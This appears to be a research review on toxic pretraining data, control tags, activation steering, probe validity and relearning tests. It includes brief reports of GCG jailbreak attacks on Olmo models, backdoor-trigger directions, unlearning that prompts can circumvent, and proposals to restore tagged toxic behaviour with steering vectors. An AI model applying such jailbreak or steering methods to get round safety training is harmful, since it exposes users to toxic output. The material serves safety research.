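The simplest comparison of the two Olmo models uses prompting instead of steering. The team began each text with an instruction to keep the output respectful, unbiased and non-toxic. With this instruction, both models had a loss of 2.62. The clean model's ToxiGen score fell from 41.40 to 32.12, and the 10% model's fell further, from 49.50 to 29.07. On RealToxicityPrompts, the instruction barely affected the clean model but lowered the 10% model's score from 46.08 to 24.84. The 10% model therefore did better on both sets of prompts, and this result doesn't depend on the choice of heads, direction or steering strength.

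Prabhumoye and colleagues developed two tagging methods, MEDA and INST. MEDA puts a toxicity score in front of a sample. Its original form uses only two scores, "toxicity: 0.5" for most toxic samples and "toxicity: 0.1" for half of the clearly non-toxic ones. INST uses the written labels described earlier. At test time, the user puts the benign score or label in front of the prompt.

The weakly steered 10% model beat both tagged models on both toxicity scores and on loss. But the team didn't steer the tagged models, so the models differ in how they were controlled as well as in their pretraining data. The prompted 10% model is a closer match to the tagged models, since both are controlled by text placed before the prompt. INST did 10 points better than the prompted model on ToxiGen and 5 points worse on RealToxicityPrompts, and had a higher loss.

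The training data may differ too. Li and colleagues don't name the corpus they used for their MEDA and INST models, but they say the original method doesn't actively add toxic text. If they tagged only C4, those models were trained on few examples of the toxic label, while the 10% model was trained on billions of tokens from 4chan. The table would then compare tagged clean data with untagged toxic data, and would give little evidence about whether tagging the 4chan posts helps or hurts.

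Both baselines may also be weaker than the original methods. Li and colleagues describe MEDA as attaching the actual Perspective score to the text, and they prompted the model with "toxicity: 0". Prabhumoye and colleagues tried a version with raw scores, but it cut the chance of at least one toxic completion in 25 attempts by only 7%, compared with 36% for the version with two fixed values.

INST reduced the same measure by 61% in the original experiments, which also used RealToxicityPrompts. In the Olmo experiments, INST's score on that dataset was only 3% below the clean model's. These scores measure different things, but the effect on perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss, also differed. INST raised perplexity by less than 1% in a 357-million-parameter model in the original experiments. In Olmo, the loss rose from 2.60 to 2.73, which is a perplexity increase of about 14%. The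 large gaps in both toxicity scores and perplexity suggest that the Olmo version didn't reproduce INST at full strength.

A fair test would compare models trained on tagged and untagged versions of the 10% mixture, with the same prompting and steering. It should also include the tagged model without its label. In the original experiments, INST without the benign label reduced the chance of a toxic completion by only about 7%, compared with 17% for filtering.

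A more elaborate form of tagging has done better against activation steering. In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model with a separate input that describes the coming text using a vocabulary of 844 features. They report that this input steers the model more strongly than prompts or activation methods steer comparable open models, without a loss of fluency. They also confirmed the result at 400 million parameters against a conventional model of the same size and training recipe. Their pretraining text was educational web pages, so the experiment tests this kind of input and not whether toxic data helps. It does suggest that the ranking in the Olmo table, where steering beat tags, depends on how developers build the tags.

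### Fine-tuning and jailbreaks

The team also fine-tuned the models with two standard methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example answers, while direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it to favour the better of two answers. Both used general-purpose data rather than data designed to reduce toxicity.

Toxic pretraining helped little with supervised fine-tuning. Raising the share of 4chan text from 0 to 10% lowered the ToxiGen score from 39.27 to 37.62 and the RealToxicityPrompts score from 28.00 to 25.78. With DPO, the same change lowered the ToxiGen score from 38.86 to 27.45 and the RealToxicityPrompts score from 29.67 to 13.02, while the loss rose only from 2.71 to 2.73. Steering reached a similar RealToxicityPrompts score only at a loss of about 2.9. The DPO results therefore support toxic pretraining on RealToxicityPrompts, where the steering results are weakest.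 With DPO, the best share of 4chan text was 10% or 15%, depending on the dataset.

Li and colleagues don't explain why DPO benefited so much more. DPO trains on worse answers as well as better ones, while supervised fine-tuning trains only on answers to imitate. A model that represents toxicity clearly may be able to learn more from the contrast between better and worse answers.

The team also attacked the models with GCG, an automated method that searches for text that makes a model comply with harmful requests. Without steering, the attack succeeded on 80% of requests to the clean model and 82% to the 10% model. Strong steering reduced these rates to 46% and 38.5%. The gap between the steered models is 15 of the 200 test prompts, or about one and a half standard errors. Both models were steered at the same strength, but the 10% model had a much higher loss at that strength. Some attacks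 may have failed because the model could no longer write a coherent answer.

### Larger models and other concepts

No one seems to have repeated the steering experiment on larger models. Several later studies support part of the argument, that a concept is easier to steer when a linear classifier can detect it easily. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) found, across 36 datasets of different behaviours, that steering worked better when the activations for a behaviour and its opposite were well separated along the steering direction, and when individual pairs of examples differed in similar directions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that separation along a logistic probe's direction also predicted steering reliability.

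*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 between a measure of linear accessibility and the largest effect of steering, across 24 concept families in each of five models. That study compares different concepts within a model, while the Olmo experiment compares the same concept across models with different pretraining. The Olmo experiment's 0.9-point gain in average probe accuracy looks small beside the 20-point gap in ToxiGen toxicity under weak steering. If separability explains that gap, most of the improvement in separability must be in the few attention heads that ITI uses.

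Sam and colleagues make a similar comparison for compliance with harmful requests, using 1.7-billion-parameter models. Before any fine-tuning, the model trained only on safe text was the least safe under ordinary decoding, and the models given the safety data only after 20% or 60% of pretraining were the safest. With SafeBeam decoding, the model trained with that data from the start did best. These results support teaching a model about harmful content, though not necessarily by training it on raw toxic posts.

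Filtering out technical knowledge can instead make a model easier to control, as the refusal training in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* showed for token removal. *Deep Ignorance* reports a similar contrast. Its models, trained on data filtered of text related to biological threats, resisted later attempts to restore that knowledge, whereas studies that filtered toxic or generally harmful text sometimes found that safety-tuned models became easier to attack.

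Post-training does not always reverse the effect of undesirable text. DPO turned the 10% Olmo model from the more toxic of the pair into the less toxic one. But *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which varied how pretraining text portrays AI systems' behaviour, found that the effects of the mix persisted through post-training and largely survived further fine-tuning on harmless tasks.

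## Can a steering vector reproduce the tagged behaviour without the tag?

In the Olmo experiments, Li and colleagues used inference-time intervention to steer output away from toxicity. Researchers could test steering in the opposite direction on a tagged model by removing the marker for flagged content, adding a vector to the activations in its place, and measuring how much of the tagged behaviour returns. A search found no published test of this kind on a tagged language model. The nearest evidence suggests that a single vector could reproduce some of a tag's effect, but that reproducing most of it might make the model lose fluency.

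### A control token on every sentence

Earlier researchers had put control tokens in front of whole documents. Korbak and colleagues found that marking each sentence worked substantially better. They split 1.95 million documents from the Pile into sentences and used a classifier called Detoxify to estimate the probability that each sentence was toxic. Sentences below a threshold received the good token and the rest received the bad token, except for a random 1% of all sentences, which received neither.

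The paper lists a very low threshold of 0.00056, apparently a toxicity probability, so a sentence received the bad token if the classifier gave it more than about a 1 in 1,800 chance of being toxic. Many of those sentences must have been harmless. The bad token therefore marks a mixture of mild and abusive text, and a vector that accurately reproduced its effect would not make the model produce constant insults.

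To generate text, the team started each sample with the good token, then blocked the model from producing either token. A sample could run to 128 tokens, so one marker often had to influence several sentences, although in training nearly every sentence had its own. Average toxicity over 4,096 samples was 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for the untagged model. The good token also helped against hostile prompts. When an automated search looked for the worst prompt for each model, the replies had an average toxicity of 0.96 for the untagged model and 0.16 for the tagged one.

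Korbak's team give no toxicity score for the tagged model under the bad token or without a token. A rough calculation shows how uncertain the bad-token score is. Suppose the untagged model writes a mixture of what the tagged model would write under its two tokens. If half of the mixture is bad-token text, that text needs an average toxicity of about 0.027 to match the untagged model's average of 0.0141. If only a tenth is bad-token text, it needs an average of about 0.13.

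Prabhumoye and colleagues tested a tagged model without its benign label, and most of the reduction in toxicity disappeared. But testing whether a steering vector can reproduce the tagged behaviour requires a different comparison, between the same model's outputs with the toxic marker, with no marker, and with the vector instead of the marker.

### How a tag changes later activations

A tag sits at an earlier position than the text it describes, so it can influence that text only through attention. Suppose an attention head at position $t$ produces the output $z_t$, a weighted average over the positions it can draw on, when there is no tag. Now put a tag in front. Let $u$ be the information the head takes from the tag's position, and let $a_t$ be the share of its attention that goes there. Attention weights add up to 1, so the other weights shrink in proportion, and the new output is

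$$z'_t = (1 - a_t)\,z_t + a_t\,u.$$

The shift that the tag causes is therefore

$$z'_t - z_t = a_t\,(u - z_t).$$

This holds in the first layer, apart from the small effect of moving every word by one position. In later layers, the tag has already altered the other positions, which makes the shift more complicated.

Even in the simple formula, the shift depends on the text through both $a_t$ and $z_t$. The tag's share of attention, $a_t$, can change from one position to the next. If a head spread its attention evenly, for example, the tag would get 1/10 of it at position 10 and 1/100 at position 100. The other term, $z_t$, is the head's output for that particular text. The shift is close to constant only if $a_t$ is steady and $u$ is large compared with the variation in $z_t$.

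Trained attention heads don't necessarily spread their attention evenly, and how much they attend to a marker can vary with the text. In *Beyond URLs*, it varied with document quality.

Unlike a tag, a steering vector adds the same numbers at every position and creates no extra position for attention heads to attend to. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) traced how vectors that switch refusal on or off take effect in three chat models. The vectors mainly changed the information that the heads pass on, rather than which positions the heads attend to. Freezing every attention score at its unsteered value reduced the effect of steering by only 8.83%.

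This result is encouraging if the tag mainly makes attention heads pass on the same extra information everywhere, since a vector can imitate that, but less so if the tag makes heads attend to different words, such as the name of a group to attack. Cheng's team studied only refusal, though, so a vector might still be able to redirect attention when a behaviour requires it.

### The tag vector

To build a vector that stands in for a tag, researchers can run the tagged model twice on the same text, once with the tag and once without it. For text $x$, position $t$ and layer $\ell$, the shift is

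$$\Delta_\ell(x,t) = h_\ell(x,t \mid \text{tag}) - h_\ell(x,t \mid \text{no tag}),$$

and the *tag vector* is its average over many texts and positions:

$$\tau_\ell = \text{mean}_{x,t}\;\Delta_\ell(x,t).$$

Unlike the difference-of-means vector described earlier, this vector can't reflect differences in vocabulary or subject between flagged and unflagged texts, because the words are identical in both runs.

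Published recipes are similar to this one. *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control* (2026) starts with prompts that induce a trait and prompts that suppress it. The model writes a reply to each, and the steering vector is the difference between the average activations on the two sets. Because the replies also differ, the vector reflects both the effect of the prompts and the content of the replies. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* keeps the inputs more alike by attaching two different answers to the same question.

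Untagged text is a poor baseline for the tag vector. Korbak's model rarely trained on such text, so taking away the bad token removes the signal for toxicity but also gives the model an unusual input. The vector would then include a component for the presence of any tag. Subtracting activations under the good token from those under the bad token avoids this. The resulting vector represents the shift from the good mode to the bad one, so researchers should add it to text that starts with the good token.

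If the distance between the modes is the same for every text, reversing the sign of the same vector would turn bad-token text into good-token text. There is some support for treating a control as reversible in this way, since Castillo and colleagues found that reversing the signal for a concept steered away from it better than fitting a separate signal for suppression.

A tag vector also has a natural strength of 1, because it is as long as the average shift the tag causes in the activations. Most steering vectors have no such reference point. *ConVAWG* (2026), for example, describes steering models towards toxic output to generate synthetic dialogues about violence against women and girls. Its vectors come from pairs of toxic and clean comments and all have a length of 1, so the researchers have to calibrate the strength for each model. A tag vector that worked only at strength 5 might produce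 the right output, but it would not reproduce the tag's effect on the activations.

### When one constant vector is enough

A constant vector can replace the tag exactly only if the shift is the same everywhere. How far a model is from this ideal follows from a standard identity:

$$\text{mean}\,\lVert \Delta - \tau \rVert^2 = \text{mean}\,\lVert \Delta \rVert^2 - \lVert \tau \rVert^2.$$

The left side is the part of the shift that the constant vector misses, so the share it captures is $\lVert \tau \rVert^2 / \text{mean}\,\lVert \Delta \rVert^2$. If the tag shifts two texts by (2, 1) and (2, −1), the average is (2, 0) and the share is 4/5. If it shifts them by (2, 0) and (0, 2), the average is (1, 1) and the share is 1/2. If the two shifts are equal and opposite, they average to zero, and adding the tag vector has no effect, however strongly the tag affects each text.

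This share is easy to compute before any steering. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) reports that simple, related measures of separation correlate with steerability across several model families, even after adjusting for major confounders. One type compares the direction of individual examples with the steering vector, and another divides the difference between the averages by the spread around them. A high score on either doesn't guarantee that steering will work, because later layers may depend heavily on a small part of the shift that the average misses.

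The shift should vary with the text. Castillo and colleagues prove that a model can benefit from a control signal only to the extent that the signal adds information about the continuation beyond what the preceding text provides. If $C$ is the preceding text, $Y$ the continuation and $F$ the signal, the lowest possible loss on the continuation falls by exactly the conditional mutual information $I(Y; F \mid C)$. A toxic marker adds a lot of information when the preceding text is neutral but very little when it already contains several insults, so a well-trained tagged model should respond to the marker less in the second case.

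In the earlier example with cue words, the tag raised the probability of an insult to 50% regardless of the number of cue words. Suppose that a steering vector adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of an insult, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, and that researchers set its strength so that it also produces a probability of exactly 50% after two cue words.

| Cue words so far | Insults without the tag | Insults with the tag | Increase in log-odds from the tag | Insults with the constant vector |
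|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.8% | 50% | 2.6 | 17% |
| 2 | 26% | 50% | 1.0 | 50% |
| 4 | 45% | 50% | 0.2 | 70% |

The vector does too little on neutral text and too much on text that is already hostile. No single strength fixes both errors.

Adding the vector at a single layer causes another difficulty, because heads in every layer can read the tag when it is present. Without the tag, later heads that would have attended to it have to attend to something else. Researchers could locate the problem by running the test in three ways. They could first add the exact shift $\Delta_\ell(x,t)$ for each text and position, computed by running a second copy of the model with the tag, then the average shift for each position, and finally the single vector $\tau_\ell$. If even the exact shifts don't restore the behaviour, later layers must need the tag itself. If the exact shifts work but the averages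 for each position don't, the tag's effect differs too much between texts for an average to work.

### Several concepts in one vector

Steering vectors often contain more than the intended concept. Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, cite a vector for happiness that made a model more likely to comply with harmful requests, and a feature for awareness of gender bias that made age bias worse. They take two sets of texts, pair each activation from one set with its nearest neighbour from the other, subtract, and train a sparse autoencoder on the differences. This breaks a vector into separately interpretable parts. They report that a vector for unsafe replies contained components related to refusing requests, and that removing those components changed the model's behaviour in a targeted way.

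A tag vector can encode more than toxicity even when the text is identical in both runs. A tagged model should learn to predict the slang and political subjects of toxic posts after the tag, and the vector should encode these too.

This mixture partly helps to reproduce the tagged mode, because that mode is itself a mixture. A vector for pure hostility would leave out the slang. The mixture becomes a problem when its parts should vary from text to text. After the tag, one opening might lead to a racist joke and another to a threat. The average of the two shifts contains half of each, so the steered model may produce a weaker version of both, or a joke where the tag would have led to a threat. Researchers could apply the method of Hiramatsu's team to the individual tag shifts to see whether a few components explain them, and whether the model uses different components for different texts.

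### Measuring recovery

*Recovery* is the share of the tag's effect that steering reproduces. If $r$ is the share of outputs that a classifier flags, then

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{r_{\text{steered}} - r_{\text{untagged}}}{r_{\text{tagged}} - r_{\text{untagged}}}.$$

All three rates come from the same tagged model. "Untagged" means that model running without the tag, not a separate model trained without tags. Suppose the model's output is flagged 60% of the time with the tag, 10% without it, and 40% with the vector instead. Recovery is then (40 − 10)/(60 − 10), or 0.6. A value of 0 means the vector had no effect on the rate, and a value above 1 means it had a larger effect than the tag.

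The measure is only reliable when the tag has a large effect. With 1,000 outputs in each condition, the recovery of 0.6 above has a standard error of about 0.04. If the rates were 15% with the tag, 10% without it and 13% with steering, recovery would still be 0.6, but the standard error would be about 0.26. This could be a problem with a model like Korbak's if its bad token has only a mild effect.

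A good average can also hide large errors. If the three rows of the cue-word example are equally common, the average rate of insults is 26% without the tag, 50% with it and about 46% with the constant vector. Recovery is then 0.82, even though the rate with the vector is off by 33 points on neutral openings and by 20 points in the other direction on hostile ones. Reporting recovery separately for each kind of prompt would show these errors.

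Long outputs also make a vector's effect harder to measure. Once a steered model has written one insult, its own text makes further insults more likely, so a vector could start the behaviour without sustaining it. Cheng and colleagues avoid this problem when they measure how much of a steering effect a small part of the network can account for. They compute a ratio of the same form as recovery, but on fixed text, at the positions where the steered and unsteered models would choose different next tokens. The same method would show whether a tag vector changes each prediction as the tag does.

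### Three controls

Any large enough vector will disturb a model, and a classifier may flag some of the disturbed output as toxic. The first control is therefore a random vector of the same length. If random vectors raised flagged output from 10% to 15% in the example above, they would reproduce a tenth of the tag's effect without any information about the tag. In a model with 768 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of only about 0.04 with any given direction, so it will hardly ever point towards toxicity and is an easy control to beat. The tag vector for an unrelated marker, such as a web address, would be a harder control, because training has also taught the model to respond to that direction.

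The second control measures fluency. In experiments by Castillo and colleagues, a grading model's scores for the intended concept kept rising even after steering had made the text incoherent. *ConVAWG* describes checks on perplexity and diversity alongside its toxicity scores. A fair recovery figure would use the strongest steering that keeps fluency close to its level under the tag.

The third control is a vector fitted in the same way to a filtered model. If the tag is a special token that the filtered model has never seen, the model has no learned response to it, and the vector shouldn't increase toxicity. If the tag is instead a written label such as "This is a toxic post", the filtered model can learn its meaning from ordinary text, so the label and its vector might have some effect even without training on tagged posts. Any extra effect in the tagged model would then depend on that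 training.

The steering vectors for the two models should also be comparable in length relative to the activations they modify, because activations differ in scale between models. Castillo's team found that the typical activation length at the steering layer was 13 in one 3-billion-parameter model and about 7,500 in another. Adding a vector of length 10 would nearly double the first and barely change the second.

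### A control input that training builds in

*Steerable by Design* (Castillo et al.) comes closest to comparing a trained-in control with a steering vector. In its model, an encoder processes a description of the coming text, and a decoder writes the text in the usual way. The decoder can read the encoder's output at every position, but the text can't change that output.

To make the training data, the team split web pages into segments and used a sparse autoencoder on a Google model to find which features each segment contained. The encoder received some of the features present in the segment and some absent from it. The researchers also spliced together segments from different documents, which made the preceding text less useful for predicting the next segment and the features more useful. The model also learned to predict the next segment's features, so it can write without being given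 any. To steer it, researchers blend its predictions with the features of the concept they want.

The experiment covered 100 concepts, such as loans and mortgages, and a language model graded the replies from 0 to 2. At 3 billion parameters, full-strength steering through the encoder raised the average concept score from 0.27 to 1.31. The quality score, which combines fluency and instruction following, fell only from 1.33 to 1.19. Difference-of-means vectors reduced quality much more on comparable models. On Qwen2.5-3B, a vector raised the concept score from 0.29 to 0.94 but lowered the quality score from 1.77 to 0.92.

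These models differ in their training data and design, so the team repeated the comparison at about 400 million parameters with a conventional model trained with the same data and recipe. Steering through the encoder reached a concept score of 1.51 with a fluency of 0.85. Difference-of-means steering reached a concept score of 1.43, but with a fluency of 0.05. In adversarial tests on the models' inputs, steering through the encoder was generally more robust than the other methods.

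One of their baselines resembles a text tag more closely than the encoder does. They took Pythia, a conventional model with 2.8 billion parameters, and fine-tuned it further on conversations that had a list of features and their levels in the prompt. They also steered Pythia with difference-of-means vectors before this extra fine-tuning. Treating the feature list as the tag gives a rough recovery figure for each strength of the vector:

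| Control on Pythia | Concept score | Quality score | Share of the list's effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.28 | 1.44 | 0 |
| Vector, strength 0.2 | 0.50 | 1.01 | 0.26 |
| Vector, strength 0.4 | 0.82 | 0.25 | 0.64 |
| Vector, strength 6 | 1.11 | 0.03 | 0.98 |
| Feature list in the prompt | 1.13 | 1.34 | 1 |

Without the quality score, the vector would seem to reproduce the list almost completely. With it, the usable part is about a quarter.

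This is only an analogy to the test needed for tagged models. The vector and the list acted on different versions of the model, and the researchers fitted the vector to examples of each concept rather than to the shift that the list causes. Pythia was also unusually fragile. The vectors did better on Qwen, which was trained on far more text, so a low figure on one model is weak evidence about others. A vector fitted to the shift that a tag causes might also do better, since it wouldn't include accidental differences between the example texts.

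### Overriding a control and reproducing it

Castillo and colleagues also tried to cancel the encoder's effect from inside the model. While the encoder steered the 3-billion-parameter model towards a concept, they subtracted a direction for that concept from the residual stream, about three quarters of the way through the layers. They fitted the direction both as a difference of means and as a linear probe. They recorded how much of the concept score they could remove while the text kept at least 80% of its fluency.

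| Method that steers towards the concept | Removed by the difference-of-means direction | Removed by the probe direction |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder in the 3-billion-parameter model | 39% | 15% |
| Difference-of-means vectors, three other models | 51–65% | 24–46% |
| Prompts, linear-probe vectors and small fine-tuned updates, three other models | 10–43% | 7–31% |

The trained-in control was therefore about as easy to weaken as steering added after training. The middle row exaggerates how fragile difference-of-means steering is, at least for the first direction, because subtracting a vector of the same kind undoes the steering. Compared with the methods in the last row, the encoder was near the weaker end against the first direction and in the middle against the second. The 95% interval for its 39% runs from 17% to 46%, so its exact rank is uncertain.

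The smaller model held up better. At 400 million parameters, the attack removed concepts from the encoder-steered text only when it also removed fluency.

These results suggest that the encoder's influence acts at least partly along directions that a constant vector can change, even though the control signal enters by a separate route. A tag has no separate route, so its effect should be at least as susceptible to such a vector.

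But cancelling a control is easier than reproducing it, because a direction can be necessary for a behaviour without being sufficient. Suppose a model writes an insult only when its activations represent both a hostile tone and a person to attack. Subtracting the hostile direction stops the insults, but adding it while the model writes a soup recipe doesn't produce any, because the activations don't represent a person to attack. To test reproduction in the same model, the researchers could let the encoder use its own predictions, add the directions they had subtracted, and compare the result with steering through the encoder.

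The encoder also differs from a toxicity tag. It describes hundreds of features of educational web pages, including absent ones, and updates the description for every segment. A toxicity tag encodes one judgement, often appears only once at the start, and competes for attention with a growing amount of text. One vector might imitate the tag more easily because it is simpler, but the tag's effect may also depend more on position.

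Research on models trained to respond to a hidden trigger offers some evidence that a steering vector might reproduce the tagged behaviour without the tag. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in image classifiers, a single direction could largely reproduce the triggered behaviour without the trigger, though less clearly when the trigger varied from image to image.

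A direct test on language would take little compute. Korbak's models have 124 million parameters and trained on 3.32 billion tokens, which takes roughly 2.5 × 10¹⁸ operations, probably less than a day on one modern graphics processor. The code and data are public. Researchers could retrain the tagged model with a higher threshold, so that the bad token marks clearly toxic text, and leave about a tenth of sentences unmarked, so that the model behaves normally without a token. They could compute the tag vector on one set of texts, choose the layer on a second, and measure recovery at strength 1 on a third.

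## What do probe and steering differences show about retained knowledge?

If a steering vector restored the tagged behaviour without the tag, this would show that the tagged model could still write that way, but not whether it had kept facts from the tagged text. A probe can score higher for reasons unrelated to knowledge, and steering can change a model's vocabulary without making its statements true. Tests of how quickly a model relearns removed material come closer to measuring stored facts. Researchers have run such tests on filtered and untagged models, but apparently not on tagged ones.

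### Recognising, distinguishing and producing flagged text

A model can keep the ability to recognise flagged text, to distinguish between kinds of it, or to produce it. For example, a model recognises a forum post that threatens an ethnic group if its activations separate the post from friendly ones, and distinguishes it if they also separate it from a racist joke. The model can produce such content if it can write a fluent threat. For an article about bone cysts, the three abilities would be recognising that the text is medical, distinguishing it from an article about infections, and correctly stating what a bone cyst is.

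Writing the medical article is a harder test than writing a threat because the article has to be factually correct as well as fluent. One filtered model in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* wrote that "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria", which uses medical vocabulary but is false. This fits the probe results, in which filtered models separated medical text from other text well but distinguished two branches of medicine poorly.

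A model can also store a fact that it no longer produces. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) describes training a model on one new fact after another. The model later failed every test question about some facts it had been taught as repeated statements. It still gave those statements a higher probability than before it had learned them, retaining about 69% of the original gain in log-probability. Most of its wrong answers repeated the newest fact.

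For facts, Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give an exact definition of removal. Let $Y$ be the answer to a question that nobody could guess from general knowledge, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949, and let $\theta$ be the model's weights. The weights contain no information about the answer if

$$I(\theta; Y) = 0,$$

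where $I$ is mutual information. In other words, if the true answer had been different, the weights would not have been predictably different. A filter that catches every mention of a fact meets this condition automatically. A tagged model trains on those mentions, so it probably doesn't, however well it behaves without the tag. Toxicity has no single answer to put in place of $Y$, so researchers have to measure it through abilities instead.

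### Control tasks with random labels

A probe is itself trained on labelled examples, so a high score may reflect what the probe has learned from them. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for this. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for the part of speech of each word, with 45 possible labels. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. The labels have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can predict them only by identifying each word and memorising its label. *Selectivity* is the difference between the two scores:

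$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and memorised enough of the random labels to score 71.2% on them, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The network's 0.1-point advantage on parts of speech is therefore poor evidence that ELMo represents grammar better than the linear probe's score indicated.

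Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between two sets of activations. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 points against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes were more accurate on the first layer because its activations make it easier to identify the word. Li and colleagues found a similarly small gain in Olmo, about 0.9 points on average, and report no control task.

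The method suits the medical probes best, because those probes classify individual tokens. Researchers could randomly label each word in the vocabulary positive or negative, so "catheter" might be positive and "thrombus" negative, and fit the same probe to these labels. If the two models scored equally well on real medical labels but the filtered model scored higher on the random ones, the filtered model's medical score would depend more on word identity than the unfiltered model's.

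Toxicity needs a different control because it is a property of whole texts. Assigning a random label to each ToxiGen statement would be uninformative, because no training statement reappears in the test set and any probe would score about 50%. The random labels have to be assigned to something that recurs, such as the demographic group a statement mentions.

A probe's accuracy on a control task depends on the model's activations as well as the probe's capacity. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), control accuracy dropped substantially when the researchers replaced a trained model with a randomly initialised one. A comparison between models should therefore report both task accuracy and control accuracy, not just the difference between them. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that control tasks reward memorisation and don't resemble language, because they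 give a word like "love" the same label everywhere, although it can be a noun or a verb. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead scores a probe by how few bits it takes to transmit the labels using the probe. This penalises a probe that needs many examples or a complicated rule, even if its final accuracy is high.

### Style, vocabulary and unused information

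A probe that passes a control task may still detect the wrong property. If toxic test texts mention certain groups more often, a toxicity probe can score well by detecting the group. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) addresses a similar problem with probes that predict whether a hidden state will lead to a correct answer. These probes could have succeeded by detecting only the state's position in the text, so the researchers trained control probes on the real labels shuffled among states at the same position. The original probes beat the controls by an average of 0.284 AUC in one model and 0.263 in another, so they were detecting more than position.

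The same design would work for toxicity. Researchers could shuffle the toxic and non-toxic labels among statements about the same group. This would keep the rate of toxic labels in each group the same but remove the connection between a statement's label and what it expresses. A probe that detects only the group would do equally well on the real and the shuffled labels.

Shuffling works only for properties the researchers have thought of. Testing the probe on a new source of text, without refitting it, also guards against ones they have missed. For example, they could test probes fitted to ToxiGen on comments under news articles. If the model trained with 4chan posts kept its lead there, ToxiGen's style and vocabulary would be a less likely explanation for that lead.

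The probed information may also play no part in the model's output. To check this, researchers can remove the probe's direction $w$ from each activation,

$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w,$$

so that $w \cdot h' = 0$ and the probe can no longer tell texts apart. If the model relies on that direction, it should become worse at judging whether a post is toxic, and its own output may change too. Removing a random direction should have much less effect. If nothing changes, the model either ignores the information or holds a second copy elsewhere. The second case is realistic, as the truthfulness experiments described earlier suggest.

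Low probe scores are also unreliable evidence that knowledge is missing. Deeb and Roger point to models treated with Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), a fine-tuning method that scrambles the activations for text about an unwanted subject. Probes on these models score poorly, yet some prompts still extract the information. A probe reads only the activations for a given input, so it can miss a fact that is stored in the weights but appears in the activations only for other prompts.

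### Words that steering can add and facts that it can't

If a steering vector makes a tagged model write abusive posts without the tag, the model is capable of the behaviour, but showing that it learned this from the tagged posts requires the comparison with a filtered model described earlier. The filtered model may respond to the same vector, because a model can learn a behaviour from even a little leftover flagged text. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 could produce some basic French after training on English pages with occasional snippets of French.

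Steering may fail because the vector is a bad one. Researchers can rule out some causes by applying the same method to a concept that both models certainly have, such as cookery or football. If that vector works and the toxicity vector doesn't, a general fault in the method is less likely. Researchers can also put a few examples in the prompt. If a model continues a list of insults, it is able to produce them even if steering fails.

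Steering is much less able to restore facts, and the calculation at the last layer shows why. Let $u_i$ be the output vector of token $i$ and $h$ the final activation, so that the token's score is $u_i \cdot h$. Leaving aside the rescaling that many models apply before this step, adding $\alpha v$ changes the difference between the scores of two possible answers, $a$ and $b$, by

$$\alpha\,(u_a - u_b) \cdot v.$$

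The change is the same for every question, because the question doesn't appear in this expression. Suppose a quiz asks whether various diseases are bacterial or viral. A vector towards medicine may raise the scores of both "bacterial" and "viral". If it favours "bacterial", it does so equally for botulism, which is bacterial, and measles, which is viral. The answers will contain more medical words, but they'll be no more accurate on a balanced quiz.

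A vector added at an earlier layer can affect different questions differently, because later layers combine it with the rest of the text. The weights determine how they combine it, so if training never connected botulism with a bacterium, the later layers have no such connection to use. However, a vector fitted to the answers could carry a few facts into the model, so the test questions should cover facts that were not used to fit the vector.

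Steering results mean different things for toxic language and factual knowledge. If a filtered model writes insults when steered, it has combined familiar words in a hostile way, which is little evidence of how many toxic posts it trained on. But if a steered model correctly answers questions that nobody could answer by guessing, it must have learned the answers in training. A tagged model could pass such a test only if steering made it output facts that it stores but doesn't normally give.

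### Relearning as an independent test

In a relearning test, researchers train the model further on the missing material and measure how quickly its performance rises, so the result doesn't depend on finding the right direction. If traces of the material remain, the model should learn faster than one that never had it. *Lost but not erased* (2026) used this test on speech models that had switched from one language to another. The researchers retrained the models on the first language and counted the training steps needed to reach a fixed accuracy, checking every 100 steps.

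An experiment on forgetting French supports using relearning to measure what a model's activations retain. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer on English and French, then on English alone. Long before 100 steps of English-only training, the model had almost stopped writing French. Its activations still distinguished coherent French sentences from shuffled ones until about step 100, when the distinction began to fade. The model recovered French immediately when the team reintroduced it before that point, but relearned it much less readily afterwards. Output alone would have suggested that the French was gone in both cases.

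*Hidden* knowledge here means knowledge the model had before step 100. Earlier evidence of hidden toxicity is less direct. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), which introduced the prompts used in the Olmo experiments, found that further pretraining could make a model less likely to write toxic text spontaneously, but some prompts still led it to produce toxic text. The paper raises the question of whether a model can ever fully forget toxic pretraining data.

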